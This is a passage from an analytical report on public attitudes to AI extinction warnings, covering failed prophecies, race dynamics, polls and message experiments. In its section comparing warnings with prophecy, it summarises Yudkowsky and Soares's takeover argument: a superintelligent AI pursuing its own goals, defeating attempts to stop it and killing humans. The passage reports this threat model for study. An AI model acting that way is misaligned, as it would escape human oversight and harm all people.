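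Critics also point to the long record of failed apocalyptic predictions. Thelot cites a list of more than 200, most of them religious. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds secular fears about nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation. It accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning, but questions why so many people expect technology to destroy civilisation. *Memetic Judo #1*, a defence of AI safety, calls the record of failed predictions a legitimate but weak argument from past experience.

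One weakness of dismissing extinction warnings because past ones failed is that nobody would survive to record a correct one. People looking back will always find that every such prediction failed, even if humanity was very lucky to survive. Failed predictions of famine or social collapse still count against the people who made them, because plenty of people would have survived to confirm them. The record is therefore a good reason to distrust someone who has repeatedly predicted disasters, but it provides little evidence about whether a new technology could cause extinction.

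### Three AI warnings and a prophecy

Defenders of AI warnings often say the warnings differ from prophecies because they are conditional, give causal reasons and call for human action. The table compares three well-known warnings with chapter 4 of the Book of Jeremiah, which Lagerkvist and colleagues use as an example of prophecy. The warnings are a 2022 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the 2023 statement that Altman signed, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California.

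| Text | Source of authority | Conditional? | Testable? | Role for human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremiah 4 | God | Partly | Hardly | Repent |
| 2022 post | Yudkowsky's judgement | Hardly | Hardly | Improve very poor odds |
| 2023 statement | The signatories' expertise | By implication | No | Reduce the risk, by unstated means |
| 2025 book | A causal argument | Yes | In part | Halt development worldwide |

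In Jeremiah 4, the prophet sees the earth in chaos, the heavens without light and the cities in ruins. He speaks for God and gives no date. The chapter is only partly fatalistic, because Jeremiah also tells Jerusalem to cleanse its heart so that it may be saved. But God later declares that he will not turn back. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces unconditionally that Nineveh will fall in forty days, yet the people repent and God spares them. Lagerkvist and colleagues note that a prophet's presence was a reason for hope, because it meant there might still be time to avert the disaster.

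AI warnings and prophecies can both be conditional, so conditionality is a poor way to tell them apart. Russell Johnson makes a similar point in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, where he compares religious believers who expect some people to be spared if they are faithful with AI researchers who expect humanity to survive if AI has human values. The two differ more clearly in their source of authority, because AI warnings rest on causal arguments that anyone can examine without accepting a revelation.

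**The 2025 book** makes such an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares reason as follows:

1. Developers do not write modern AI systems line by line. They grow them through training, and do not understand what results.
2. Training a system to perform well does not reliably give it the goals its developers want.
3. A system far more intelligent than humans would pursue its own goals and defeat any attempt to stop it.
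4. Humans would die because the system would use the resources they need, or because it saw them as a threat.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that governments should agree to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, and should monitor the computer chips needed to build it. The title is a conditional warning. Yudkowsky used the same form in *Time* in 2023, when he wrote, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die".

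In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, El Louadi (2025) divides their argument into three steps: an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself; then superintelligence; then lethal misalignment, in which the system's goals lead it to kill people. El Louadi can examine each step separately because Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for their conclusion. El Louadi also says that they expect disaster within a decade, but in the book they treat the date as much harder to predict than the outcome.

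Researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether training gives today's systems unintended goals, but its conclusion is harder to test. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first one able to kill everyone, so good results today would not reassure them much. One biblical test of a false prophet was whether the predictions came true, but applying it to this warning would require building superintelligence.

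The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is a single sentence, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no causal argument, so readers have to trust the researchers and executives who signed it. In this respect it is closer to a prophecy than the book is, although readers can check the signatories' qualifications and find experts who disagree. No future event could prove the statement wrong, because it gives no date or probability. It assumes that people can reduce the risk but proposes no specific measures, so an executive can sign it and continue building AI.

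**The 2022 post** is the most pessimistic of the three warnings. Yudkowsky published it on 1 April, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was partly a joke, but he was serious in putting humanity's chance of survival close to zero. He wrote that if two leading AI companies backed off, a third would destroy the world about a year later.

Yudkowsky nevertheless urged people to keep trying, and defined dignity as an improvement in humanity's log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one unit of dignity. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%. In the simple model of support, where the catastrophe is a loss of 100 and the policy a loss of 5, the first improvement is worth only 0.1 and the second about 17. Measuring progress in dignity gives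 people a reason to work on improvements that would otherwise seem hopelessly small.

The post therefore predicts disaster almost unconditionally, but it isn't fatalistic. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish objects to the mindset even if the odds are as bad as Yudkowsky says, because it sounds "demotivating and depressing". A card player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. Some other readers said Yudkowsky's post had persuaded them to work on the problem, while others expected it to discourage people. These readers were already interested in AI risk, so their reactions are a poor guide to the general public's.

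### The belief that nobody can slow AI down

Two kinds of fatalism about AI are common. One is the belief that catastrophe will come whatever people do. The other is the belief that nobody can slow development, because companies compete with each other and the United States competes with China.

The two beliefs should affect policy support differently. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks a national pause would lower it only to 19%, because foreign companies would carry on. In the simple model, the pause is worth 1, less than its cost of 5. If the same person thinks compulsory safety tests would lower the risk to 10%, the tests are worth 10, so the person supports them. Someone who thinks catastrophe is certain would see no point in either policy. A survey that asked only about a pause could not distinguish these two people, because both would oppose it. Researchers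 would need to ask separately whether anyone can slow AI down and whether anyone can make it safer, and then ask about several policies.

The best argument that nobody can slow AI down is that each developer has a reason to continue whatever the others do. Suppose there are two developers, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for the first:

| | The rival halts | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
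| The first developer halts | 3 | 0 |
| The first developer continues | 4 | 1 |

Continuing is better in both columns, so both developers continue and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by halting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More competitors make the dilemma worse, because any one of them can keep the race going and each may suspect the others of cheating. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) describes how AI executives began to call Chinese AI a greater security threat than AI that escapes human control, which encouraged speed over caution. Some people who fear extinction have been just as doubtful about restraint. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky wrote that there was no "visible option" of everyone retreating to safer, weaker systems.

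But the payoffs in the table are correct only if the winner survives. Suppose continuing has a probability q of killing everyone, an outcome worth 0. If the rival halts, continuing is now worth 4 × (1 − q), which is less than the 3 from halting when q is above 25%. A developer who thinks the risk is higher than that would rather halt, provided the rival does too. Halting still achieves nothing if the rival continues, so the two sides need to make and verify an agreement, which is difficult but not hopeless. A belief in extinction can therefore weaken the case for fatalism about the race if both sides share it.

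MIRI itself has moved towards seeking such an agreement. MIRI (2024) describes its shift from technical research to public communication and policy, and a year later Yudkowsky and Soares called for a worldwide halt.

### Cloning and biological weapons

People who reject fatalism about the AI race point out that governments have restrained other technologies. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned cloning human beings, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and an international treaty banning them took effect in 1975.

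Governments have held back human cloning and biological weapons, which disproves the claim that they never hold back a technology. But both were easier to restrain than AI in some ways. Cloning people offered little profit or military power. Biological weapons were hard to control in battle, and the strongest states already had nuclear weapons. AI already earns companies a great deal of money, and governments expect it to strengthen their armed forces.

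The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single secret superintelligence could kill everyone, so a ban on AI would need much better compliance. However, AI may be easier to inspect, because training the most powerful systems takes large data centres full of specialised chips, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory.

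Johnson suggests that extinction warnings may make AI seem powerful and inevitable. He compares them to anti-war films that end up glorifying war. One of his examples is a short story by Arthur C. Clarke in which the telephone network becomes conscious and humanity dies out. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, credited the story as an inspiration. Another example is a Super Bowl advertisement in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways. These examples show that frightening stories about a technology do not always put people off it, but they are not evidence that warnings make the public think regulation is futile. To test that, researchers would have to show a warning to only some participants, then ask all of them whether governments could still stop AI.

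### "Doomer" and "cult"

Before the AI debate, "doomer" meant someone who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation. Its meaning in the AI debate is unsettled. Lagerkvist and colleagues use it for people who worry about unrestrained AI, as opposed to "accelerationists", who want to speed up its development. In *The AI Con*, which Johnson quotes, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna instead write that nearly all doomers think developing AI is a net good. They accept that some doomers are sincere, but argue that others talk about danger to make their products sound powerful and attract investment.

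That criticism fits executives who sign warnings and keep building AI, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, since they want to shut down the industry's most ambitious projects. Because people use the same word for both groups, evidence that an executive is exaggerating can unfairly discredit a campaigner who wants to stop that executive.

Critics use religious labels in a similar way. An essay by Internet of Bugs is titled *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) discusses Émile Torres, who describes AI development as in the grip of a secular religion. The phrase is meant to arouse suspicion, because it accuses people who claim to follow science of relying on faith. Torres is criticizing the people building AI, so the charge is made against supporters of the technology as well as those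 who fear it. In *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci says that language that was once "very weird" is now everywhere, and that Altman has a financial incentive to say that human-level AI is close.

"Cult" is a more serious accusation, because it implies that a group controls or manipulates its members. A group that did so could still be right about AI, but people with little time may reasonably use a group's behaviour to decide whether its arguments are worth reading. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 post described a brother who ignored AI risk because Yudkowsky seemed alarmist and "culty". Yudkowsky had already advised readers not to run through the streets wailing about doom, because others would then associate the belief with people who cannot control their emotions.

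A single anecdote can't establish how often labels have this effect. Researchers could test it by giving all participants the same argument for regulation, but describing its author as an "AI doomer" to some and an "AI safety researcher" to others. They would need to measure support for the policy as well as trust in the author, because one may change without the other. In O'Boyle and colleagues' climate experiment, making people more suspicious of doom headlines hardly changed their intention to cut emissions. Calling someone a doomer might likewise damage their reputation but have little effect on support for AI regulation.

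## Polls on AI extinction and safety policy

Most Americans worry about where AI is heading, and most want the government to do more about it. The share who expect AI to cause human extinction is harder to estimate, because changing the question can shift the result by tens of percentage points.

### How many people fear extinction

In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In August 2025, it asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It surveyed 1,287 British adults that December.

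Three American polls followed in 2026. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September.

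| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | YouGov, Britain, December 2025 | 75% |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | Politico/Public First, US, September 2026 | 63% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, US, 2023 | 46% |
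| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, US, August 2025 | 16% |

Polls that ask whether people are concerned about extinction tend to produce high figures, which is reasonable, since even a 2% chance of extinction is a good reason for concern. Far fewer people call extinction likely. The Politico figure combines 17% who thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning, so two people who both put the risk at 5% could easily choose different answers.

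Concern about AI is lowest in polls that list it alongside other dangers. When YouGov gave Americans such a list, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. AI came only slightly ahead of a religious apocalypse, at 12%.

Poll results also depend on whether people are offered a reassuring answer. In 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether AI is the latest in a long line of technologies people will learn to use, or is very different and threatens to harm humans and society. They split evenly, 49% to 49%.

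### Support for safety policy

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises a survey of 2,000 American adults that the think tank, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published in October 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two survey waves of about 1,300 Americans each, in February–March and June–July 2026. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

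| What people supported or believed | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% |
| It is highly important that the government keeps AI under human control | AP-NORC, October 2026 | About 80% |
| Slow, heavily regulated development | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 73% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 68% |
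| An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 64% |
| AI is "good enough", so pause development | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 48% |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |

Support for a pause was lower in polls that offered better alternatives. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% supported an immediate pause, but people rated each approach separately and could support several, so at least 37% must have backed both a pause and heavy regulation. Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing, which 48% preferred, and continuing, which 31% preferred. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose a pause while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but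 not stop it. The polls also differ in date and wording, but the pattern suggests that many people who tell a pollster they support a pause would settle for something milder.

Safety standards have much firmer support. Quinnipiac found 86% in favor, even with slower development mentioned as a drawback. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and for them a slowdown is a benefit.

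People may also support safety rules for reasons other than fear of extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Rules against misuse would appeal to the first group even if they had never heard warnings about superintelligence.

### Pessimists want more regulation

If pessimism generally made people give up, those with the bleakest view of AI should be the least interested in regulating it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports the opposite. Respondents said what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years, and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it. The share answering "too little" was:

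- 83% of those who expected a very negative impact;
- 57% of those who expected equally positive and negative effects;
- 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

Few pessimists reject further regulation. Only 22% of the sample expected a very negative impact, so about 4% of adults held that view and did not say that the government had done too little.

This is good evidence against a general link between pessimism and giving up, but it doesn't show whether fatalism lowers support. Someone who expects a very negative impact might have mass unemployment in mind and be confident that laws could prevent it. The regulation question is also about the past, so a fatalist could consistently say that the government has done too little and that it is now too late.

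The causation could also run the other way. People may expect AI to do harm because they think the government is failing to regulate it. Their forecast then depends on government inaction, as in the reply to the idle argument, so they have good reason to want the government to act.

Journalists sometimes confuse pessimism with fatalism. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the 17% who gave Politico's "almost certain" answer fatalistic. But Politico had asked them how great the risk was. Their answers on a pause would be better evidence of whether they are fatalistic.

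A few polls come closer to measuring fatalism. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report on the Future of Life Institute's survey, shows that 75% expected someone to develop AI as capable as human experts and 67% expected superhuman AI. About half thought companies would develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Since 73% supported heavy regulation, at least a fifth of respondents must have supported it while expecting minimal safeguards. They resemble the people who doubted that others would act on climate change and were slightly more supportive of climate policy.

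The survey also tested what people knew about current AI. Among high scorers, 86% expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers, yet high scorers were also more supportive of strong regulation. Expecting the technology evidently did not stop them from wanting to control it. Education may explain part of these differences, since high scorers were more likely to have a degree. Respondents had also just read descriptions of advanced AI, including a statement that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. People who had not read this might answer differently.

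Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, cite a 2023 survey in which 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In another British survey that September, 60% said the government was doing too little to regulate it. If opinion was stable between the two, at least 28% of adults wanted more regulation but doubted the government could regulate effectively, so low response efficacy did not stop many of them from supporting regulation in principle. Neither survey shows whether more confidence in the government would have increased support.

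### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. That month, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to Landymore. Then on 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

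This looks like a natural experiment on doom warnings. A fair comparison requires the same question before and after, and one published question fits. Quinnipiac has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives:

| Date | More harm | More good |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

The earlier figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Americans' opinion of AI became 11 points more negative in the year before March, then barely changed despite the warnings.

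This is a weak test of whether the warnings changed anyone's mind about extinction. A person could become much more afraid of a future catastrophe without changing their view of AI's effect on daily life. The last two surveys were also six months apart, so a rise in September could have cancelled out an earlier fall. Almost everyone could have heard both the warnings and Trump's dismissal, so there is no unexposed group to compare with.

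Other comparisons don't reliably show whether concern has changed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63% of Americans held that view in February 2026, close to AP-NORC's 64% in October. But 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while AP-NORC's three reported answers account for nearly everyone. Among Pew respondents who gave a definite answer, 75% said "too quickly", and comparing that figure with AP-NORC's would suggest that concern fell by about ten points instead of staying level.

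Differences in wording also caused confusion before September. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in early May. On a similar question three weeks later, the figures were 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of Independents, so the overall figure was lower. The Future of Life Institute cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 37% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. When YouGov asked in 2026 about "a technology" instead of AI, 41% were concerned. The four-point difference could come from people thinking of nuclear weapons.

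In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its September 2026 polling to that week's warnings. But worry may have started growing before the warnings, as it did in the American figures.

In the Politico poll, 60% of 2024 Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. The poll ended the day after Trump's remark, too soon to show much effect. If the remark had persuaded his supporters, a partisan gap should have opened, but Ortutay and Sanders describe concern about AI as bipartisan in October, and 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. A large shift among Republicans is therefore unlikely, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

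The Annenberg surveys offer a better way to measure such effects, because 1,241 people took part in both waves. A third wave could show whether they changed their minds after September, and whether Republicans' views changed differently from Democrats'.

### From opinion to action

Few people treat AI as a political priority. In The Argument's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

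About 2% of voters both expected extinction and gave AI priority. That works out to roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of other voters. Both estimates are approximate because of rounding, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have made people hardly any more likely to give AI priority when voting.

There is little sign of mass protest either. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. The group is much smaller than the crowd at the city's 1982 antinuclear march, though one photograph is not enough to judge the size of a movement.

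Voters had a chance to act on their concern in the November 2026 midterm elections, but no obvious way to do it. Few Americans told AP-NORC that either party would handle AI better. In Annenberg's winter survey, 24% thought Harris would have done about the same job as Trump on AI regulation, the highest share for any of eight policy areas. Someone who cared deeply about AI safety might therefore have voted on another issue. The Argument's figures date from five months before the election, so they do not show how many people voted because of AI after the September warnings.

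AI did enter the campaign through data centres, which Ortutay and Sanders report were prominent in major races. Between Annenberg's two waves, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by a statistically insignificant 2.5 points. In Quinnipiac's March survey, opponents of a local data centre mostly cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). People can mobilise against the AI industry when the harm is close to home and a local council can prevent it. Extinction warnings often lack this combination of a visible threat and an obvious remedy.

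### Why concern does not become action

Fatalism could explain the gap if people want regulation but think that nothing they do will bring it about. The polls show that many Americans expect advanced AI whatever happens, and RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes a public that sees AI's expansion as all but inevitable. High support for regulation suggests that most people do not think all remedies are useless, but they may still doubt their own influence.

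**Shallow survey answers** are another possibility. Someone who has never thought about extinction may say it is likely because the pollster raised it, then forget about it. This would explain why the belief is so weakly connected to political priorities. Even worries about jobs tend to be abstract. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own jobs becoming obsolete.

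Still, people's general views of AI are somewhat stable. In Annenberg's survey, each person's answers about AI's expected impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two waves (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), almost the same as for how often people used AI (0.66). People who say they know more about AI are also more concerned. In Quinnipiac's March survey, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and beliefs about it may be less stable.

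**Distrust of institutions** can make people more or less willing to push for AI regulation. Distrust of companies is a reason to regulate them, and 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But distrust of government makes campaigning for regulation seem less worthwhile. An October 2025 survey of 1,770 Americans found that 64% had an unfavourable opinion of Congress, which would have to pass any national AI law (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). People may also distrust warnings about AI. In the Politico poll, about half thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, but 26% thought they were marketing their products.

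**Competing worries** are the simplest explanation. In the same Yahoo/YouGov survey, 71% were concerned about affording groceries. The Argument let voters name only two issues, so a person could care a lot about AI and still not name it. The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong.

Competing worries explain why AI ranks low overall, but not why people who expect extinction rank it barely higher than people who don't. Perhaps those who expect extinction think it is centuries away, which would be another reason not to vote on it this year. Otherwise, fatalism or answers given without much thought better explain the weak connection.

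The four explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test:

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Fatalism | Among equally worried people, those who think action is useless do less, and evidence that action works makes them do more |
| Shallow answers | People who call extinction likely often change their answer a few months later, or give a very low figure when asked for a percentage |
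| Distrust | Worried people do more when a body they trust would enforce the rules |
| Competing worries | AI rises up the list when prices or wars become less pressing, even if fear of AI stays the same |

One survey could cover much of this by asking people how likely and how soon they think extinction is, how much a particular law would reduce the risk, and whether joining a campaign would help pass it. The survey should then record whether they do something that takes effort, such as writing to a politician. Without the questions about whether the law and the campaign would work, researchers couldn't distinguish fatalists from people with more urgent problems.

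## Experiments with AI doom messages

People who expect AI to do great harm tend to want more regulation, but polls can't show whether warnings increase support for it. To find out, researchers have to show a warning to people chosen at random and compare their answers with those of people who did not see it. The few AI experiments that have done this reveal more about fear of catastrophe than about support for policy.

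### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments tested the common criticism that extinction warnings distract the public from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and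 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's answers, in points on each scale:

| Belief | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
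| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. After the correction, the only significant results were the two in the first row and the 0.18 in the second. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the larger third study, so a large distraction effect is unlikely.

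The rise in concern about catastrophe was small, about 7% of the length of the scale. It is also hard to interpret because the question was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone could decide that AI is capable of killing everyone and still not expect it to.

Participants in the third study thought existential harm was less likely than immediate harm, but they rated the impact of both about the same. This is strange, since human extinction would be far worse than biased hiring. Perhaps many people did not picture extinction, or gave a high rating to anything bad. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that people were much more worried about present risks, which fits their answers on likelihood but not on impact.

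Hoes and Gilardi measured policy support in their first two studies. In both, they asked whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign one. In the second, they also asked about AI governance and policies. The article's main text doesn't report the answers to these questions because it concentrates on distraction. The data and code are public, so other researchers could easily check whether the catastrophe headlines raised or lowered support.

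### A risk article and support for regulation

An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 provides better evidence on policy. In May 2024, the researchers randomly assigned Americans to read a 405-word mock news article about AI's risks, a similar article about its benefits, or only a short definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

Compared with the definition alone, the risk article made people's view of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative. It also raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points (p = 0.008). That is a little over 0.1 standard deviations (estimated from the p-value and group sizes), less than half the average effect of fear messages on other topics. The benefits article improved people's view of AI by 0.40 points but did not significantly change their support for regulation.

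The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group faced no such filter. This left 1,330 people in the control group, 877 who read about risks and 829 who read about benefits. If the groups started out the same size, the filter removed about a third of the readers, and those who remained may have been more careful or more interested in AI. But the same filter applied to people who read about benefits, and they did not become significantly more supportive of regulation, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

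This experiment is evidence against the idea that bad news about AI makes people give up on regulating it. But the risk article covered jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life rather than doom. One of its warnings was that students might stop learning to write. Readers can easily imagine laws that would help with problems like these.

In an earlier experiment that did mention extinction, Bingaman and colleagues told some participants in 2021, in a single sentence, that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Of these participants, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who got no such message. One sentence is a weak treatment, and people who become less keen on a technology do not necessarily support a law to control it.

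### Comparing messages with one another

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

The study used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

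A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose a message about jobs appears 100 times, and people pick it as best 40 times and as worst 10 times. Its score is (40 − 10)/100, or 0.3. If those counts were reversed, its score would be −0.3.

The jobs theme had the highest average score, followed by children. Existential risk had the lowest, and it ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

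These scores only rank the messages against each other. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero, however persuasive they are. The table gives two invented cases, with the change in the share of people willing to contact their representative after reading each message:

| Message | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
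| Jobs | +10 points | +3 points |
| Children | +8 points | +2 points |
| Weapons | +6 points | 0 points |
| Extinction | +4 points | −3 points |

In both cases, people who know what would move them pick the jobs message as best and the extinction message as worst, so the scores are identical. But the extinction message raises support in case A and lowers it in case B. Researchers would need a control group that read no message to tell the cases apart, so the test can't show that extinction messages make people less willing to act.

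Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can also lower the average a lot. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have averaged zero. Messages about existential risk might also score better with different wording.

The ranking does not fit well with the explanation Trippenbach and colleagues favour, that people reject reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, yet they came third, ahead of messages about inequality and mental health. Perhaps people find such weapons easier to picture than an AI takeover.

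People may also be poor judges of what would make them act. In focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore do best in the comparison but lead to few phone calls.

Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and communications at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want stronger rules on AI, so they have good reason to find out which messages work. But they also use the results to argue for a strategy in the same paper, so independent replication would be valuable. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological theories apply to AI.

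A British trial avoids some of these problems by randomly assigning people to read about different harms. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran it in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports the results as an index of willingness to act. Reading about environmental harm scored 100, compared with 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

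This is stronger evidence that extinction is a poor message for getting people to act. The American ranking may also not predict action well, since jobs ranked first there but reached only 58 here, although the two countries may simply differ.

The index's top score is exactly 100, which suggests that it measures each message relative to the best one. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. The essay does not compare any message with a control group or give the number of petition signatures for each one. It is also a second-hand account that gets some things wrong. For example, it credits Trippenbach and colleagues with arguing that extinction stories lack a hero, when they actually argued that people struggle to relate to abstract dangers.

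Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight groups. If the trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and the share who signed would need to differ by about six percentage points between two messages to be distinguishable from chance. The essay also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but this is a correlation, and people already inclined to protest may get angry more easily.

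### Before and after a warning

Some researchers survey the same people before and after a warning instead of using a control group. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

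About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys in a way that allowed Kestin and Soares to match their answers:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
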